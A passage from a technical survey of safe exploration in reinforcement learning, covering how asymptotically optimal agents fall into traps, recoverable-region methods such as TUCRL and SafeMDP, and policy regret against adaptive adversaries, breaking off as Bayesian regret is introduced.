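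The same mechanism keeps Thompson sampling returning to the two-step detour in Leike's example. For every k there is a candidate world in which the detour becomes worthwhile after step k, and a failed attempt rules out only the worlds in which it should have been worthwhile by then. *AIXIjs* (2017), Aslanides's software demonstration of such agents, concluded that to be asymptotically optimal in an uncertain world with traps, an agent has to be "gung-ho" enough to eventually fall into one.

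### Stay or go as the smallest case

World G is the heaven that the proof would construct for world B. It matches B until the agent has gone once, and then gives a reward of 1 at every step, so it is ν(1) for a behaviour that lasts one step.

If B is the true world, no value exceeds 1/2, so No Heaven holds. As long as the agent stays, the context "has not gone yet" occurs on every step, and the event "the agent goes" is one action away. Staying changes nothing, so this event can't become inaccessible and must therefore happen with probability 1. The direct argument in the previous section gives the same result, because optimality in G requires the agent to go, and B looks the same as G until it does.

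The theorem holds even if the agent has strong evidence that going is a trap. Suppose that in B the agent first watches a million others go and receive nothing afterwards. A world in which a million others go and get nothing, but the next agent to go gets 1 for ever, is implausible but computable. Asymptotic optimality requires the agent to do well there too, so it still goes. This is true even if the agent gives that world a prior probability of one in a trillion, because the definition doesn't weight worlds by their probability.

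Cohen and colleagues note that theorists already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in recoverable environments fall into traps when placed in environments that contain them. They consider their own result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than sublinear regret. It is arguably also more dangerous, because some agents can meet it.

### Is incapacity so bad?

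Under the theorem, destruction may instead become inaccessible to the agent. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. But they argue that a person or an autopilot would lose a huge amount of capacity by losing every means of self-destruction, and they note that mental hospitals restrict even pens.

This is persuasive for an agent that acts in the open world, but an agent can avoid disaster in more ways than the word "incapacitated" suggests. Add a third action to stay-or-go, "lock", which permanently removes the option of going and leaves the reward at 1/2 for ever. An agent could lock on the first step and then follow Inq. It would still be asymptotically optimal, because nothing it does on the first step affects that, and it would be safe in B. In G it would give up 1/2 per step for ever, so locking is a trap there.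 With this action available, an agent can be asymptotically optimal without meeting disaster in B. But asymptotic optimality doesn't favour locking over going, so an agent would need some other reason to lock first.

Someone other than the agent can also block access to traps. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents arranging a child's surroundings so that the child can recover from almost any mistake. Parents can accept a broken arm, but not a broken neck. By the time the child has to judge dangers alone, it should know enough to recognise which unknowns are too risky to investigate.

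### Worlds that nobody believes in

A second objection is that the proof relies on absurd worlds, such as one that turns into paradise after the fourth crossing of a bridge. A designer would have little reason to make an agent do well in such worlds, and if the designer can exclude them, the lemma no longer follows.

The 2020 paper goes beyond fully observable systems with finitely many states because it aims to understand advanced agents in the real world, which isn't such a system. If the result held only for these simple systems, one could hope that the problem would go away as AI advanced, just as one may hope that self-driving cars will stop crashing as they improve. The paper states that the result applies to any agent that chooses actions, observes the payoff and can't exclude any computable environment in advance.

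The class of environments is so wide that no computable policy is asymptotically optimal across all of it, and Cohen and colleagues noted in their 2019 paper on Inq that this holds for random policies too. Taken literally, then, the theorems apply only to agents that nobody can build. The theorem for strong optimality may apply to even fewer agents, because Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class.

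The argument doesn't need the whole class, which weakens the objection. Showing that the agent eventually tries a particular ruinous behaviour requires only the worlds where that behaviour is rewarded after some number of attempts. In stay-or-go, one such world is enough. An agent that must be optimal in a small, computable class faces the same problem whenever the class contains a world where some dangerous action leads to paradise instead, and the agent can only tell the difference by trying it. To avoid the result, a designer has to know something about the dangerous actions in particular, because shrinking the class isn't enough by itself.

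### When the rewards are already nearly perfect

The No Heaven assumption can fail. If the agent's value in the true world approaches 1, an imagined heaven would be no better, and step 4 of the proof no longer holds. Cohen and colleagues give the example of designers who decide to pay an agent near-maximal rewards forever and build it to recognise this. Such an agent could stop exploring, which would amount to freezing its policy.

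They also say that the exception makes no difference for any agent described so far. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything whether or not a heaven is accessible, because their exploration depends on what they might learn and not on how much reward they already receive. The assumption therefore limits what the theorem proves about all possible agents, but it gives no reason to think the known ones are safe.

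Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a related idea to design an agent. They scale the true rewards into a narrow band at the top of the range that the agent considers possible, say from 1 − δ to 1. By trying an untested action, the agent can then gain at most δ but might lose nearly everything, so a Bayesian agent with a broad enough prior becomes reluctant to try anything new. This agent doesn't aim for asymptotic optimality, which would require it to eventually check even a possible gain of δ.

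### How long it takes

The theorems give no time scale, since an agent can follow any cautious policy for 10¹⁰⁰ steps before switching to Inq and still be asymptotically optimal. Someone building a machine to last ten years could fairly argue that a disaster guaranteed only in the limit is irrelevant to their machine.

The guarantee of good performance, like the result that the agent ends up in a trap, holds only in the limit. A designer who disregards the trap because they care only about the next ten years therefore has no reason to rely on the guarantee either. To benefit from this kind of exploration within ten years, the designer has to let the agent explore within ten years, and in a dangerous world that exploration is risky.

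Cohen and colleagues offer some experimental evidence from a 10 × 10 grid, in which they ran approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. Reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 on every step for ever. An agent that blindly enters ten new cells in such a grid has only about a one in ten chance of avoiding every trap. Over 20 simulations, all three did worse than an agent, described in a later section, that leaves its exploring to a mentor who knows where the traps are. Cohen and colleagues report that the three explored until they fell in, even though their prior gave every cell an equal chance of being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. The experiment used a single small and unusually dangerous environment, and the agents could plan only six steps ahead, so it shows that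 such agents can fall into a trap early but doesn't establish that they usually do.

Agents also get caught in traps for reasons unrelated to the theorem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents on a slot machine whose best-paying arm may hide a trap. Bayesian agents whose prior badly underestimated the danger pulled that arm repeatedly and had high rates of catastrophe. This happened whether they used Thompson sampling or chose whatever looked best, so a bad prior can be enough even without a drive to explore. An agent that prepared for the worst instead of assigning a probability to the world being risky did as well or better in risky worlds, but had much higher regret in a relatively safe one.

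### Giving up the goal

Ebtekar and Cohen accept the theorem and abandon asymptotic optimality. In their summary, to learn an optimal policy, an agent must eventually explore every finite sequence of actions, including those from which it can't recover. This claim is slightly stronger than what the 2020 paper proved, because it omits the No Heaven assumption and the possibility that destruction becomes inaccessible. They conclude that in fully general environments an agent can't guarantee its own safety and needs outside guidance. They also warn that an agent that survived its exploration might still be unsafe, because a policy that is optimal for the reward as written can be catastrophic for what the designer meant.

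Cohen and colleagues had drawn a similar lesson for research on safe exploration. They thought the field should first settle what it is trying to achieve, because the familiar goals are unsuitable. They proposed instead an agent that eventually does at least as well as a mentor, and left open whether there is a stronger guarantee that doesn't doom the agent that meets it.

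## Comparing with the best policy inside a recoverable region

A more modest goal than asymptotic optimality is to do as well as the best policy within a part of the environment where the agent can recover from its mistakes. Theorists call such a part "reachable", but they use the word in two senses. Some mean every state that the agent can get to from the start, and they assume that it can always get back, which removes traps from the problem. Others mean only the states that the agent can visit and safely return from. They leave traps in the environment but forbid the agent to enter any other states.

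### Which states lead to which

An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states this condition as a finite diameter. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives the usual definition of a slightly larger class, weakly communicating MDPs. These have one communicating group of states that the agent cannot leave, and possibly other states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. In both classes, the best long-run average reward is the same from every state.

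In a multichain MDP, which is the general case, the best achievable long-run average reward can depend on the agent's current state. A single run may then not supply data from every part of the environment that matters. The agent may need several runs, but an agent that can fall into a trap has only one.

The stay-or-go example is multichain in both worlds. Even G, which has no trap, isn't weakly communicating, because an agent that always stays never leaves the starting state.

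### How TUCRL stops chasing unreachable states

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) addresses the practical problem that designers often list states the agent can never reach. For example, a standard taxi simulation has 500 states, one for each combination of taxi position, passenger position and destination, and the agent can't reach 100 of them.

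Optimistic algorithms fail when such states exist. UCRL, the best known of these algorithms, keeps a range of plausible values for every reward and transition probability, and follows the best policy for the most favourable world within those ranges. It assigns the maximum reward to any state it has never visited, and assumes that each action leads there with the highest probability the data allow. If the state is unreachable, no visit ever corrects the assumed reward, so UCRL keeps trying to reach it and its regret grows linearly.

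Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, truncates these hopes. It works in episodes:

1. It computes the same ranges as UCRL and divides the states into those it has visited and those it hasn't.
2. For each action in each visited state, it counts the number of tries, N. If N exceeds roughly √(t/SA) at step t, with S states and A actions, it sets the probability of moving from there to any unvisited state to zero.
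3. It finds the best policy for the most favourable world that remains.
4. It follows this policy until it has about doubled its tries of some action or has entered a new state, and then starts again.

TUCRL's threshold rises over time because an agent that always ignored unvisited states could stay in one part of the environment and never find the rest. With SA = 200, the threshold is 10 at step 20,000, so TUCRL assumes that an action the agent has tried about 50 times doesn't lead to unvisited states. By step 500,000 the threshold has reached 50, and if the agent hasn't tried the action again, TUCRL treats it as a possible route to them.

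For rewards between 0 and 1, and up to constants and logarithmic factors, TUCRL's regret is at most

D√(ΓSAT) + D²S³A

where Γ is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to. In the first term D, Γ and S describe only the part that the agent can reach, so the diameter is finite again. The second term covers an early phase in which regret may grow linearly, and its S includes the unreachable states. For D = 10, S = 100 and A = 2 it comes to 2 × 10⁸ steps. In the taxi simulation TUCRL learned while UCRL's regret kept growing linearly, though Fruit and colleagues had shrunk the confidence ranges to a hundredth of the width that the theory requires.

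Regret of order √T is worse than the logarithmic regret that algorithms can achieve when every state is reachable. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives a single algorithm that achieves the best possible logarithmic rate in every communicating MDP. Fruit and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can match this rate without knowing in advance whether the unvisited states are reachable.

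Their example resembles stay-or-go, except that a failed attempt does no lasting harm. One action gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives no reward but leads, with probability ε, to a state that gives 1 per step. If ε is 0, each attempt loses 1/2, so an agent with logarithmic regret can make only about log T attempts. If ε is 0.01, the agent needs about 100 attempts to find the better state. An agent whose attempts grow like ln T reaches 100 after e¹⁰⁰ steps, about 3 × 10⁴³. One that makes √T attempts needs only 10,000 steps, but its regret is of order √T when the better state doesn't exist.

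### The traps that TUCRL's assumption excludes

In their abstract, Fruit and colleagues present TUCRL as the first algorithm to explore efficiently in any finite MDP without prior knowledge. Their theorem depends on a condition they call Assumption 1. In the multichain version, they assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach from there.

This assumption allows traps only where the agent can never go, because a trap it could enter would belong to the reachable set and have no way back. The title is technically correct because the full set of states doesn't communicate, but the states the agent can reach must. The assumption therefore serves the same purpose as recoverability in Leike's theorem.

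Fruit and colleagues state the condition and call it fairly common in practice. That is reasonable for the problems they discuss, since games and simulations that return the agent to a starting position satisfy it. Fruit and colleagues leave open the case of an agent that starts in a state it must eventually leave for good.

Stay-or-go violates the assumption in both worlds, so the regret bound doesn't apply to either. TUCRL would still choose to go if it were used there. Because it has never tried going, its optimistic estimate of the reward for going remains at the maximum, while its estimate for staying falls closer to 1/2 with each step it stays.

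Most later work keeps some version of the restriction. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), which adds constraints to the reward problem, leaves the multichain case open because a key step in its proof may fail there. Plaut and colleagues obtain sublinear regret in multichain MDPs with traps, but their agent can ask a mentor for help.

### Policies that keep a way home

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) begin by rejecting the assumption that the agent can always return to where it was. For example, a model helicopter can't recover from a crash by itself, and a careful skier doesn't descend into a valley that has no lift. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require the agent to choose only policies that preserve its ability to return.

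Suppose that the agent leaves its home state s₀ under an outbound policy, and that somebody recalls it at a random time T, with probability 1 − γ on each step. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets back to s₀ after the recall) ≥ δ

The probability covers the agent's uncertainty about the world as well as chance events on the way out and back. The return policy must be the same for every world the agent considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel justify this with an example of two equally likely worlds, where the way back is up in one and left in the other. A way back exists in both, but an agent that doesn't know which world it is in may not find it.

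They also explain why they restrict policies rather than mark individual states as safe. An action with a small chance of disaster can be acceptable once but ruinous if the agent repeats it forever, so safety depends on how often the agent takes it.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. The agent plans as if the world were the average of its candidate worlds, and subtracts a penalty wherever it is unsure what an action does. Every policy that meets this condition is δ-safe, but the agent also rejects some δ-safe policies. In Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, the penalty was about twice as large as necessary.

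They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, using real terrain data for an area of 2 km by 1 km. The rover could drive down steep slopes but could climb only gentle ones. After 15,000 steps they measured how much it had reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its map:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

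The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution therefore helped exploration here, although the loosest safety requirement helped most, and a requirement of 1 prevented the rover from exploring at all. The table covers a single piece of terrain, so it is weak evidence of how often a rover with a 0.70 requirement would get stuck elsewhere.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a return to where the rover landed, because the algorithm replans at every step and treats the current state as its new home. Small risks can add up. If each of 100 steps carried an independent 2% risk of losing the way back, the rover would have only a 13% chance of completing all 100 without losing it.

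### Growing a safe region from a safe start

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) gives a guarantee for the whole run, but assumes more. The agent knows where each action leads and starts in a set of states it knows to be safe. It must avoid states whose safety value r(s) is below a threshold h, but it doesn't know this value outside the starting set. The value changes by at most a known amount L per unit of distance, so a measurement in one state is evidence about nearby states.

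The agent adds a state to its safe set only if the state passes three tests:

- **Safe:** some state s′ already in the set satisfies r(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h, where d is distance and ε the measurement error.
- **Reachable:** the agent can enter it from the set in one step.
- **Returnable:** the agent can get from it back to the set through safe states only.

If h = 0, L = 1 per metre and ε = 0.5, a measured safety value of 3 certifies everything within 2.5 metres, as long as the agent can get there and back. Each addition allows new measurements, and the set grows until nothing else qualifies. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their SafeMDP algorithm never enters an unsafe state and explores the whole safely reachable region, up to accuracy ε, after finitely many measurements. (Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, not of return.)

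On a simulated area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, SafeMDP explored over 80% of that region in 525 iterations. A version that checked slopes but not return routes quickly got stuck with no safe path to its next target. A version that ignored the slopes treated every location as one it could return from, and drove into the crater. Turchetta and colleagues used narrower confidence ranges than their theorem requires, so the experiment supports the method but doesn't test the theorem's guarantee.

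SafeMDP explores the region without seeking reward there. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the safest policy is often to stay put. They add a second phase in which the agent maximises its reward inside the certified region, and prove that the resulting policy is near-optimal there.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, keep the two phases but replace the slow statistical model. In their Mars simulation, safe exploration took 0.79 seconds with no safety violations, compared with 10.73 seconds and one violation for Wachi and Sui's method. Murali et al. prove that after the exploration phase, the agent's value is within 2β/(1 − γ) of that of the best policy confined to the safe space, where β is the remaining uncertainty about each state.

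They make this comparison from the agent's current state, as own-path regret does. This is harmless here because the agent can return from every state it visits, so its actions haven't lowered the standard it must meet. The bound is loose. With their experimental settings, β has to exceed 0.08, so the permitted loss is more than 0.16 per step, while the learned policy earned 0.981 per step on Mars. The permitted loss also never shrinks to zero, so the bound guarantees near-optimality but not sublinear regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, had already noted that the work of Moldovan and Abbeel and of Turchetta and colleagues lacks regret bounds.

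Perfectly predictable, known movement is a strong assumption for a machine that might skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows random movement, provided that the agent knows the probabilities. A state counts as returnable if the agent can get back with probability 1 without leaving the safe states. This works when there are finitely many states. The paper relaxes the return requirement in continuous spaces, and it loses the guarantee when there are several moving objects, because an object can shift and block the way back.

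### Agents that have to discover what is irreversible

All these methods rely on the agent recognising a one-way step before taking it. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tests agents that must learn this from experience. In one task, a simulated robot arm moves objects on a table, and an object that falls off is out of reach for good. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended this way rose from 0.10 to 0.95 for agents that were never reset. With a shelf added within reach to catch the objects, just as many went over the edge, but none was lost for good.

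In a simpler navigation task, algorithms built for safety or recovery also got trapped more often as the danger grew. One was *Learning to Undo* (2025), which estimates reversibility and rolls back bad steps. It had reduced catastrophic actions by over 99% in its own experiments. An agent that planned with a learned model did better. It fell into the trap while exploring, but its final policy crossed the danger zone at speed without getting caught.

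Designers can sometimes tell a software agent how reversible its actions are. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a registry that lists how reversible each of an AI agent's tool calls is, so the agent doesn't have to find out by trying.

### What staying costs

In stay-or-go, the agent knows that going is irreversible. The only policy that always keeps a way back is to stay forever, which has a value of 1/2 in both worlds. With x again the share of its discounted future that the agent stakes on going, regret against this comparator is

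Regret in G = −x/2

Regret in B = x/2

Staying has zero regret in both worlds, and any policy that might go has positive regret in B. Staying therefore minimises worst-case regret, whereas against the fully informed comparator the minimising policy was to gamble with x = 1/2. In B, the agent loses x/2 by going and can never recover it, so this criterion penalises disaster.

Changing the comparator doesn't replace the restriction on the agent, though. An agent that stays for 10,000 steps at γ = 0.99 and then goes has almost no regret in B but is certain to end in the trap. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition has a similar gap, because the agent will probably be recalled before a late disaster. At γ = 0.99, staying for 389 steps and then going is 0.98-safe. Their algorithm would avoid this, because it replans at every step and, when its plan mixes several actions, takes the one with the best chance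 of return. Turchetta and colleagues' rule excludes going at any time.

By staying, the agent gives up 1/2 per step forever in G. Whether this sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how likely G is and how bad B is. If G has probability p, going at once has an expected value of p, so staying is better only when p is below 1/2. If the reward in B is −10 per step after going, the expected value is 11p − 10, and staying is better until p reaches about 95%. The sacrifice looks reasonable when the agent has little evidence and disaster is much worse than the safe option.

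The rule is harder to defend when the agent has good evidence about where a step leads, because the rule ignores that evidence and considers only whether the agent could undo the step, not whether it would want to. An agent that knows for certain that it is in G still may not go, because it couldn't return from paradise either. The rule also forbids the "lock" action from the previous section, which would protect the agent in B without reducing its reward.

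This leaves out decisions as important as landing the rover on Mars. The rover can't return to Earth, so the rule would have forbidden the landing. Its designers decided that the trip was worth making, and the algorithm starts from a patch of Martian ground that somebody has already declared safe.

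## Policy regret: counting the future that the learner's own actions brought about

An agent confined to a recoverable region gives up everything beyond an irreversible step. Policy regret does not restrict where the agent may go. It evaluates the comparator on the consequences of the comparator's own actions rather than the learner's. Regret from the start is similar in this respect, but policy regret comes from online learning, where the standard definition of regret leaves out the consequences of the comparator's actions.

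In online learning, a player chooses an action on each round of a repeated game and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. Whatever determines the losses is called the adversary. An oblivious adversary, such as the weather, is unaffected by the player's actions. An adaptive adversary reacts to them, as a market may react to a large trader. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe an adaptive adversary by a list of functions f₁, f₂, …, where the loss on round t is fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) and X₁, …, Xₜ are the player's actions so far. The player sees only its own loss. Such an adversary is an environment in the sense of the first section, because the history of actions determines what comes next.

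### Two formulas

Both measures compare the player with the best single action y, repeated for all T rounds:

Standard regret = max over y of E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)]

Policy regret = E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

Policy regret equals standard regret (also known as external regret) when the adversary is oblivious. If the adversary is adaptive, the standard formula describes an impossible situation, in which the comparator plays y but the adversary still responds to the player's actual actions.

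Arora and colleagues point out that this leaves a loophole, because an algorithm with low standard regret may be "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose that after a certain action the adversary always assigns a loss of 1 on the next round, whatever the player does. A player that repeats this action loses 1 per round, but so does every alternative on the same history, so the player's standard regret stops growing.

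The stay-or-go example shows how far apart the measures can be. Over T = 10,000 steps without discounting, and with rewards in place of losses, both measures charge 1/2 for every step of delay in the good world G. They differ only in B, where going is a trap:

| Policy | Either regret in G | Standard regret in B | Policy regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never go | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Go at once | 0 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
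| Stay for 69 steps, then go | 34.5 | 0.5 | 4,965.5 |
| Toss a fair coin once: go at once or never | 2,500 | 0.25 | 2,500 |
| On every step, go with probability 1/101 | 50 | 0.5 | 4,950 |

Standard regret equals own-path regret in every row because both measures place the comparator in the learner's current position. Minimizing standard regret therefore requires disaster here too.

Standard regret is also more short-sighted than own-path regret, because it changes only one action at a time. Suppose that in G the agent receives nothing on the step when it goes and 1 on every step afterwards. An agent that never goes then has a standard regret of 0, because going on any given step would have earned it 1/2 less on that step, but its policy regret is 4,999. Standard regret can therefore leave out the loss from missing a permanent heaven, as well as the loss from entering a permanent hell.

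Policy regret counts both, because in this example it is undiscounted regret from the start. As before, no policy keeps it sublinear in both worlds.

### The impossibility theorem

Arora and colleagues give a short proof of the general result. Any algorithm has some action y that it plays in the first round with probability p > 0. The adversary assigns zero loss in the first round. If the player's first action was y, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the player does. Otherwise, the loss is always 0.

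The player's expected loss is p(T − 1), which Arora and colleagues round to pT. Its standard regret is zero, because from the second round on the current action doesn't affect the loss. But a player that had repeated any other action from the start would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is also p(T − 1), which grows linearly with T. The player can't prevent this by learning.

This adversary is a trap that the player enters on its first move, much like Kosoy's pair of worlds. A player that falls into the trap and then loses every round has performed perfectly by the standard measure.

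The adversary in the proof knows the player's algorithm but not how its random choices will turn out. A player that picks its first action at random from 100 therefore has only a 1% chance of falling into the trap, and its policy regret is about T/100, which is still linear in T. The regret is much larger if the adversary instead makes every first action a trap except the one the player is least likely to choose. With 100 actions, the player has at most a 1% chance of choosing the safe one, so its policy regret is at least 0.99(T − 1).

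A particular algorithm can also have linear policy regret without a trap. EXP3, a standard algorithm for slot-machine problems, keeps a probability for each arm and shifts it towards arms with lower losses. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that copies these calculations and sets each arm's loss equal to its current probability. EXP3 drifts towards choosing all k arms equally often and keeps losing about 1/k per round. If a player stuck to any one arm, its losses would fade because the copied algorithm would make that arm less and less probable. EXP3's user could switch to that policy at any time. The impossibility theorem, by contrast, requires permanent damage because it covers every algorithm.

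### Playing in blocks

Sublinear policy regret becomes possible if the adversary has bounded memory, meaning that each loss depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. A penalty for switching actions is an example with m = 1.

Arora and colleagues turn any algorithm with low standard regret into one with low policy regret:

1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds each.
2. At the start of a block, let the original algorithm choose an action, and play it for the whole block.
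3. At the end of the block, give the algorithm the average loss, as if the block had been a single round.

During the first m rounds of a block, the adversary may still be reacting to the previous block. After that it remembers only the current action, so the losses are the same as if the player had never played anything else. The comparator's imaginary history and its real one therefore agree, apart from at most m rounds per block. If the original algorithm has a standard regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, and τ is greater than m, the policy regret is at most

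τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

Longer blocks reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. If R(J) grows like J^q, the best block length gives policy regret of order T^(1/(2 − q)). For q = 1/2, the usual rate in multi-armed bandit problems, this is T^(2/3).

With R(J) = √J, a million rounds and blocks of 100, the bound for m = 1 is 20,100, or about 2% of the largest possible loss, compared with 1,000 for standard regret. For m = 50 it is 510,100, more than half of the largest possible loss. For m = 100 the theorem gives no guarantee, because the adversary's memory is as long as a block.

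Arora and colleagues left open whether another method could beat these rates. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, showed that T^(2/3) is essentially the best rate even if m = 1 and the player sees the losses of all actions after each round. Their lower bound is T^(2/3)/(500 log₂ T), which is about 1 for a million rounds, so it establishes how fast the regret must grow but gives little information about its size in practice.

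### Bounded memory rules out permanent harm

With a memory of m, the player can undo any mistake by repeating a better action m times. From then on, its losses are what they would have been if it had played that action from the start. A mistake therefore adds at most m rounds of loss relative to that action, whereas a trap adds loss on every later round. In world B, the reward at step t depends on whether the agent has gone at any earlier step, including the first, so no fixed m is large enough for every t. The T^(2/3) bound therefore assumes that there are no traps and gives no guidance on how to behave near one. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee covers traps, but it relies on a mentor.

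*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) replaces the fixed cutoff with a weaker condition, allowing unlimited memory if the total sensitivity of the losses to past actions is at most of order √T. This condition also excludes traps, because a single step into one changes every later loss and the changes add up to order T.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that bounded memory serves the same purpose as the assumption of fast recovery in earlier work. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, identified traps as the difficulty for a learner whose actions affect its world. They call a world "value-stable" if, after any k actions, an agent that then learned the truth could catch up with one that had acted optimally all along, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than k. They prove that for any countable class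 of such worlds, there is a single policy that achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every one. Their result covers random environments with unlimited memory, but it gives no rate of convergence, and Arora and colleagues describe the algorithm as intractable.

Value-stability requires more than being able to catch up eventually. One example is a ladder on which only the bottom rung gives reward. If the agent can jump down from any height, the environment is value-stable. If it must climb down one rung at a time, the environment isn't value-stable even though the agent can always return, because after n steps up it needs another n steps to get back.

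Ryabko and Hutter use a second example to show that slow recovery can make learning impossible. Action a always gives a reward of 1. Action b gives 0, but in some worlds it gives 2 once the agent has taken it more times in a row than it has ever taken a. An agent that has taken action a 1,000 times must therefore go more than 1,000 steps without reward to find out whether b will give 2. It also has to keep repeating the test, because in some worlds b starts to give 2 only after the agent has taken a often enough. If b never gives 2, each test lowers the agent's average reward to 1/2 or less, when it could have been 1. If the agent stops testing, it fails in one of the worlds where b gives 2.

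For environments where mistakes can be irreversible, Ryabko and Hutter lower the benchmark to the best average reward that an agent could still secure after the worst possible history. De Farias and Megiddo, in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, had taken a similar approach to learners that choose among "experts", which are strategies for recommending actions. Their learner works in phases, following one expert for many steps to observe how the environment reacts. Ideally the learner would find out what each expert could achieve if followed exclusively from the start, but they note that a learner attempting this "cannot avoid committing fatal 'mistakes'". They therefore define an expert's value as the average reward it can secure after any history. Their learner matches the best expert's value in the long run if it never stops exploring but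 the share of phases it spends exploring shrinks toward zero.

These lowered benchmarks have the same effect on stay-or-go as asymptotic optimality. In G, the benchmark is 1, which the agent can reach only by going. In B, the worst history is one in which the agent has already gone, so the benchmark is 0, which an agent in the trap meets. A learner that satisfies the criterion in both worlds is certain to go.

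### When the two measures conflict

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that low policy regret does not guarantee low standard regret, even though policy regret looks like the stricter measure. They also proved that against some adversaries no player can keep both low.

In the smallest version of their example, the player chooses between 1 and 0 and receives rewards that depend on its last three actions. If all three are 1, it receives 1/2. If the previous two are 1 and the current one is 0, it receives 1. Otherwise it receives nothing. Playing 0 after two 1s therefore earns an extra 1/2 immediately, but the player must then play 1 twice for no reward before it can earn anything again. The best policy is always to play 1, for a total of about T/2. But its standard regret is also about T/2, because standard regret compares it with playing 0 on every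 round and calculates each reward as if the previous two actions were still 1, which gives a total of about T.

To keep its standard regret low, a player has to take the bonus nearly every time it is available. The 2018 paper states that such a player must end up with almost no reward. This is too strong, because a player who repeats 1, 1, 0 earns the bonus on every third round, for a total of T/3, and has no standard regret. The theorem still holds, because this player earns about T/6 less than one who always plays 1, so its policy regret is linear.

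Arora and colleagues argue that such adversaries are artificial and that a real opponent usually pursues its own interests. They show that the conflict disappears in two-player games if both players use algorithms, such as EXP3, that have low standard regret and are "stable", meaning that their behaviour changes little when the opponent's last m moves change. A stable opponent reacts so slowly that ignoring its reactions makes little difference.

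The result is weaker than it sounds where lasting harm is possible. For this theorem, the 2018 paper redefines policy regret so that the comparator replaces only the player's last m actions and keeps all the earlier ones. The two definitions agree against an opponent with memory m, but an opponent that is a learning algorithm can remember the whole game. Under the new definition, an agent in world B that went at once would have a regret of m/2, however long it lived, because after m steps the comparator would also be in the trap.

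*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) allows the comparator to change its strategy over time instead of repeating a single action. It too restricts memory, by requiring players to behave similarly after similar histories.

### Faster learning against an opponent with fixed habits

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends policy regret to games in which two players affect a changing world that neither can fully see. Over T episodes, the learner's policy regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the game. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on T, even if the learner sees the full state and the opponent has no memory.

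The rate is better than T^(2/3) because the opponent's behaviour in each episode is a fixed function of the learner's last m policies. The learner can study this function, whereas the adversary in Feng and Loh's lower bound may change the losses from round to round. Arora's algorithm selects the policy that looks best under the most favourable model consistent with its data. It plays this policy for m − 1 episodes to let the opponent settle into its long-run response, and discards the data from those episodes. It then collects data for up to twice as many episodes as in the previous stage, but stops early if the results contradict the model.

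Two assumptions exclude permanent harm. The first is that the opponent's response depends only on the last m policies. The second is that every episode begins in a new state drawn from the same distribution, so a self-driving car that crashed in one episode would start the next one undamaged.

Arora also considers an opponent whose memory fades, so that each episode's influence is multiplied by λ with each later episode. The warm-up then has to last about ln(2T)/(1 − λ) episodes. For a million episodes, that is 146 at λ = 0.9 and 14,509 at λ = 0.999. At λ = 0.99999 it is about 1.45 million, so the game would end before the learner finished warming up its first policy.

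## Bayesian regret: averaging over a prior with discounted rewards

Theorists who prove that policy regret is sublinear do so by assuming that no harm lasts. Without that assumption the worst case stays linear. Bayesian regret replaces the worst case with an average. The comparator still starts where the learner starts, so entering a trap still counts against the learner. But somebody must now supply a prior w, which gives each candidate environment μ a probability w(μ). Then

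BReg(π, w) = Σ w(μ) · [V\*(μ) − V(π, μ)]

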